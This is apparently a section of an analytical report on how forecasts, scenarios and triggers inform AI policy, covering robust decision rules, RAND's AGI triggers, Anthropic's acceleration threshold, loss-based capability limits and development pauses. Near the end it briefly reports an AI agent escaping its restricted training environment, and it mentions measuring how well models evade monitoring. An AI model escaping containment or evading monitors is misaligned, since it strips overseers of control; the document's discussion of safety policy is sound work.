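Proponents of robust methods reply that the average is as arbitrary as the numbers behind it. Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break is above about 12%, and hardly anyone could defend an estimate of 20% against someone who preferred 10%. A plan that is best for one guess may do very badly under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a related complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they call estimates of the chance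 that AI will destroy humanity "pseudo-quantification".

Discussion doesn't always lead forecasters to agree on a probability. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists began more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

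The robust approach tests each plan across the range of probabilities that people are willing to defend. The table does this for the example, using chances of a break from 5% to 40%. The last column shows each plan's largest expected regret, which is regret calculated from expected costs.

| Plan | Break 5% likely | Break 20% likely | Break 40% likely | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
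| No preparation | 5.9 | 14.4 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| Staged plan, 70% chance of timely warning | 5.1 | 8.1 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| Full preparation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.9 |

A Bayesian who settles on 20% chooses the staged plan, and so does someone who wants low regret across the range. A more cautious person, who picks the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost, chooses full preparation because it never costs more than 10. Someone who refuses to name a single probability therefore still has to choose a decision rule.

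Mogensen and Thorstad raise the deeper objection that measuring a plan's robustness by counting futures equally resembles giving those futures equal probabilities. Limiting the range to between 5% and 40% is also a judgement about what is likely. They think proponents may be able to answer this objection. They also note that robust methods are too new for anyone to have observed their long-run results, so there is little evidence that people who use them do better.

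The estimated loss deserves as much suspicion as the probability. The larger the claimed loss, the lower the threshold for acting, so a large enough claim could justify preparing for almost anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Sarma and colleagues see the same danger in arguments that being unprepared for advanced AI would do far more harm than preparing too early. The harms of excessive precaution, such as research that is never done, are spread out and hard to measure, so people tend to give them too little weight.

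In many decisions, both camps would recommend the same action because every probability anyone would defend falls on the same side of the threshold. The disagreement matters in practice when the range of probabilities includes the threshold and a wrong choice would do serious harm. In those cases, evidence that narrows the range is more useful than further argument about the exact probability.

### Using forecasts to choose between scenarios

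Scoblic and Tetlock propose getting that evidence by combining scenarios with forecasting questions. Their example is a set of four scenarios that RAND wrote about China in 2050: "triumphant", "ascendant", "stagnant" and "imploding". The scenarios cover such a wide range that it is hard to base a policy on them. A forecasting question must pass what they call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails, and the questions that pass are often too narrow to guide a strategy.

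Their solution is to use scenarios to choose the questions. For each scenario, analysts write a cluster of precise short-range questions whose answers would suggest that the scenario is starting to happen. For a scenario in which China triumphs, the questions included whether China would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Forecasters give probabilities and update them. If the forecasts in a cluster all move in the same direction, policymakers have a reason to reconsider their strategy before any of the events has happened.

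Precise questions also make it harder for analysts to see whatever they expect. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a study of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging which current events would prove historically important. A varied set of questions reduces the damage from choosing a few bad ones.

A question is useful only if its answer is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. In the worked example, suppose a sign appears in 70% of cases where the trend is about to break and 10% of cases where it isn't. Seeing the sign raises the chance of a break from 20% to 64%, and the chance of an early arrival to 39%. Not seeing it lowers the chance of an early arrival to 7%, below the threshold. If there is time to wait for the sign, and the only choices are full preparation and none, checking for it is worth about 2.

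Now suppose the sign appears in 40% of cases before a break and in 20% of the others. The chance of an early arrival is then 22% if the sign appears and 12% if it doesn't. Both are above 10%, so the sign doesn't change this decision. The question about 10% growth in China may have had a similar weakness, because even a country on its way to triumph could easily grow more slowly than that.

Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate their method but don't report a trial of it, so its value in practice is still uncertain. RAND has since developed the idea with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Their five-step method, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, gives priority to drivers of change that are both important to the policy and uncertain. A forecast's value depends on the same two things, because it can't improve a decision if the answer is irrelevant or already known.

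### A short procedure

1. List the options, including waiting and partial preparation, with the cost and lead time of each. Work out the probability at which the best option changes.
2. Start with the trend forecast and add the chance that its stability assumption fails. Use a range if nobody can defend a single number.
3. If the whole range is on one side of the threshold, choose accordingly. A better forecast would not change the decision.
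4. If the range includes the threshold and the lead time allows it, wait. Decide in advance which signs to watch for and when to look at the decision again.
5. If there is no time to wait, follow the best estimate, provided that the forecasters have a record on similar questions at that range and the organisation could survive a miss.
6. Otherwise, choose a plan that does acceptably across the range. Choose a staged plan only if there is good reason to expect a warning in time.

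## How forecasts, scenarios and triggers are used in decisions about AI

Sarma and colleagues wrote their RAND report mainly for American officials, who have to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) without an agreed date for it. They advise these officials to use forecasts the way defence planners use possible wars. Defence planners choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, then work out responses. They prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, for example, without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues argue that agencies should do the same for AI, and that some of their contingencies should assume very fast AI progress.

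*Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), which Britain's Government Office for Science wrote for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, described five scenarios for 2030. They differed in how capable and safe AI became, who controlled it, how widely people used it and how well countries cooperated. The Office intended them to inform discussion at the summit and to give officials something to test policies against, not as predictions. One scenario, "AI Disappoints", assumed that capabilities would improve only somewhat by 2030. AI had already improved more than that by 2026, although the slow adoption in the same scenario could still happen.

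### Which policies need a date

Some policies make sense whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues put technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination in this group. Other policies suit only one view of when AGI will arrive. Strict near-term safety requirements fit the view that AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs fits the view that it is not. Officials who choose such a policy should state their assumption about timing and decide when to revisit it.

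The report also matches each area of policy to the evidence that should set its timing.

| Policy area | What should set the timing | What has to be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Capabilities that a model has demonstrated, even if nobody has released it | Evaluators with access to unreleased models |
| Research and industry | Nothing: investment continues whatever the forecasts | Researchers and computing centres, which take years to train or build |
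| Jobs and welfare | Observed changes in employment, wages and productivity | Retraining schemes and unemployment insurance, which take years to legislate |

A government can wait for job losses before it pays out benefits, but it has to design the payment system earlier, so it still needs a forecast of when the losses might come. For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they think being caught unprepared would be far worse than building evaluation capacity too early.

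They are less convincing about how much the date matters. A footnote calls the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". But an agency that started a two-year programme in early 2026 would finish too late if AGI arrived in 2027, and with time to spare if it arrived in 2030. The report concedes that many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

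### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise any plan built on long timelines if, for example, AI can complete several-week software projects without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

People could still disagree about whether either trigger had been met. If "several weeks" means two working weeks, the date of the first depends on how reliable AI has to be. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon was about one working week, so if horizons double every 110 days, AI will reach two weeks less than four months after that model. But a planner might want AI to succeed 80% of the time. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, reaching two weeks takes a year. The report acknowledges a different weakness in the second trigger. Companies may have to automate more of their research just to keep progress at its present pace, so AI could pass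 the trigger's 50% mark without progress speeding up.

Sarma and colleagues want such observations to feed a regular reassessment, held more than once a year if timelines are short, rather than act as "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and saturated tests that were supposed to stay hard for years, and policy changed little each time. They conclude that nobody can specify the right threshold or response far in advance. But the same history also suggests that a trigger that only starts a discussion may not change much either.

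### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AI progress can alter that progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their clearest example is Moore's law in the chip industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company expected to fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. The industry's roadmaps used the law as a baseline, which helped firms and governments coordinate years of investment.

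Anyone who extended Moore's law was assuming that chip companies would keep aiming at it. That assumption was fairly safe until heat became the limit, after which a shared target could not keep clock speeds rising.

Forecasts of danger can prompt people to prevent what they predict, which makes them hard to score. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If companies do slow down, perhaps partly because of this forecast, its failure to come true won't show that the forecasters were wrong. The project could make scoring easier by giving one date that assumes a slowdown and another that assumes none.

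Forecasters and people at AI companies also move in the same social circles, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. Their own report shows how difficult that is becoming, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the draft, although RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

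### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic has a trigger of its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra summarises the July 2026 version. The company crosses the threshold when both of these are true:

- It observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
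- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just under two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

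METR had read the private version as part of its investigation of Anthropic's pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, using figures in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

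They may differ partly because they were answering different questions. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) paraphrases Anthropic as saying it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The threshold instead compares the present pace with an earlier one. On METR's estimates, Anthropic's pace in October was 1.9 times the earlier pace but would have been about 1.2 times that pace without AI, so AI was speeding up research by a factor of only about 1.6. Someone could therefore honestly answer "well below two" to the first question and "about two" to the second. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic's private estimate was already close to two.

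Anthropic was also judging the models it had in July, while METR's main estimate includes data up to October, and the newest internal models raised that estimate. The baseline is debatable too, because METR used the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate in that period was 10% above the average, a speed-up of 1.9 would be only 1.7 relative to that rate.

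The data can't resolve differences this small. Anthropic's earlier pace was about 15 points a year on its capability index, so twice that pace is 30 points a year and 1.7 times is about 25.5. After three months, the two would be about one point apart, which is less than the gap between what dprkay takes to be versions of the same model. Two is also near the middle of METR's 95% interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. So no one could have known whether the true figure in July was 1.97 or 2.03.

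Whether Anthropic meets the threshold depends more on the threshold's wording than on the exact estimate. The first condition is met if Anthropic *expects* a doubling, and the second requires only that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic is close to meeting both, since it puts its speed-up just under two, believes the figure is rising and says it may meet the threshold imminently. It could reply that its August estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it did not yet expect to reach two.

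Outsiders have little evidence to settle this, and METR says that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence that Anthropic removed. Other evidence has weakened. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that its staff survey was weak evidence. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated by August. The post adds that the company still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction.

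A threshold defined as a probability would suit this evidence better. Anthropic could commit to act once the chance that its pace has doubled exceeds, say, 25%. If responding to a false alarm does much less harm than missing a real acceleration, the threshold should be well below 50%. The company would still have to be willing to act, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that AI companies will honour thresholds they set in advance if crossing one looks harmless at the time.

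### Limits tied to pretraining loss

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a trigger that is easier to measure. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would share a series of limits, defined by loss together with other measures. Each company would promise to stay below a limit until it had met a set standard for understanding and monitoring how its AI behaves.

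A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would relax them as safety methods and human abilities improve. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

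Loss has advantages as a trigger. Lorica notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can therefore check a model against the limit before reinforcement learning. Past models also give some idea of what a given loss means in practice. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

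People can agree on a limit for a model's loss without forecasting when a model will reach it, but a company needs to know roughly when that will happen to judge whether its monitoring will be ready. Suppose the limit is 0.04 below the latest model's loss. At the rate the loss of OpenAI's models was falling before February 2026, a new model would reach the limit in about 22 months. At the rate since then, it would take about three. A monitoring programme that needs a year would be ready in time at the earlier rate, but at the later rate the company would have to pause for about nine months or break its commitment.

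Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has three objections. The first is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the figures below, with capability measured on Anthropic's index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
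| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 was much more capable. There was a similar but smaller mismatch among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies can shift the measured loss by changing the training setup or test format. Each company also measures loss on its own private code. A public test set would make the levels comparable, but its text could end up in training data, and models would then predict it too well.

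The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous than pretraining. Citing the same post, Lorica adds that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. Progress might then jump when the limit is relaxed.

All three objections point to the same weakness, which is that a limit on loss protects people only while a given loss continues to mean roughly the same level of capability. That is a stability assumption, and the limit gives companies a reason to make it false. The objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, of how well models can evade monitoring and of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have outside evaluators working inside companies. That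 would be harder to game, but METR and Anthropic have just struggled to agree on the last of these measures.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting an input instead, the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Their definition has to work even when companies relabel their research, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. If the definition covers reinforcement learning, companies gain nothing by moving computing power there from pretraining. The weakness of this limit is that companies keep getting more capability from the same computing power. For that reason, one commentator quoted by Mowshowitz prefers using perplexity to limiting computing power, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

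### Waits, a slowdown or resilience

Thresholds like these did not trigger the slowdowns that companies announced in autumn 2026. In September an AI agent escaped from its restricted training environment at OpenAI, and the company responded by pausing work on its strongest models. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to a specific incident.

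Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, whenever a model is much stronger than the last. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. He opposes a general pause.

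None of this depends on a date, because the wait begins whenever a company has a new model. The wait also lengthens each development cycle by a larger proportion as progress speeds up. Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every six months, each model helps to build the next, and a wait delays the next model by its full length. A 14-day wait then makes each cycle 8% longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it a third to a half longer. If AI cuts the cycle to two months, 14 days adds 23%, and 60 to 90 days makes each cycle two to two and a half times as long. The real effects would be smaller, because researchers can do other useful work during the wait. People may also fail to find a problem before a fixed wait ends.

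The AI Futures Project has called for a pause or slowdown, and its case depends heavily on when AI could take over AI research. If safeguards need three years of work and AI could take over within one, companies can finish the safeguards in time only by slowing down. If AI won't be able to take over for ten years, they can build the safeguards without stopping. A pause that starts too early delays useful products and may lose political support before the systems it was meant for exist. The project's forecasters changed their predicted dates sharply within three months in 2026. A supporter of a pause might see this as a reason to act at once, while a sceptic might see it as a reason not to rely on the dates.

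A company that slows down alone also risks falling behind its competitors. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argues for shared rules so that cautious companies aren't put at a disadvantage. Waits and loss limits carry the same risk, but a company acting alone falls further behind the longer it delays.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on what happens outside the AI companies. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They therefore want to reform institutions, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A hospital benefits from being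 able to keep working through a cyberattack whether the chance of one is 2% or 20%, so people can agree to pay for some protection without agreeing on the probability, although it is harder to decide how much to spend without an estimate.

Their position doesn't require a date for AGI, but it assumes that organisations will go on adopting AI much more slowly than AI improves. Sarma and colleagues, citing Narayanan and Kapoor, accept that a dangerous capability may face practical barriers outside the laboratory. They also warn that if AI quickly automates a wide range of office work, people could lose jobs faster than retraining schemes can absorb them. Nor does an attacker have to wait for a whole industry to adopt AI. Hospitals and power companies need years to replace vulnerable systems, so even a policy of resilience works better if the most capable AI arrives later.
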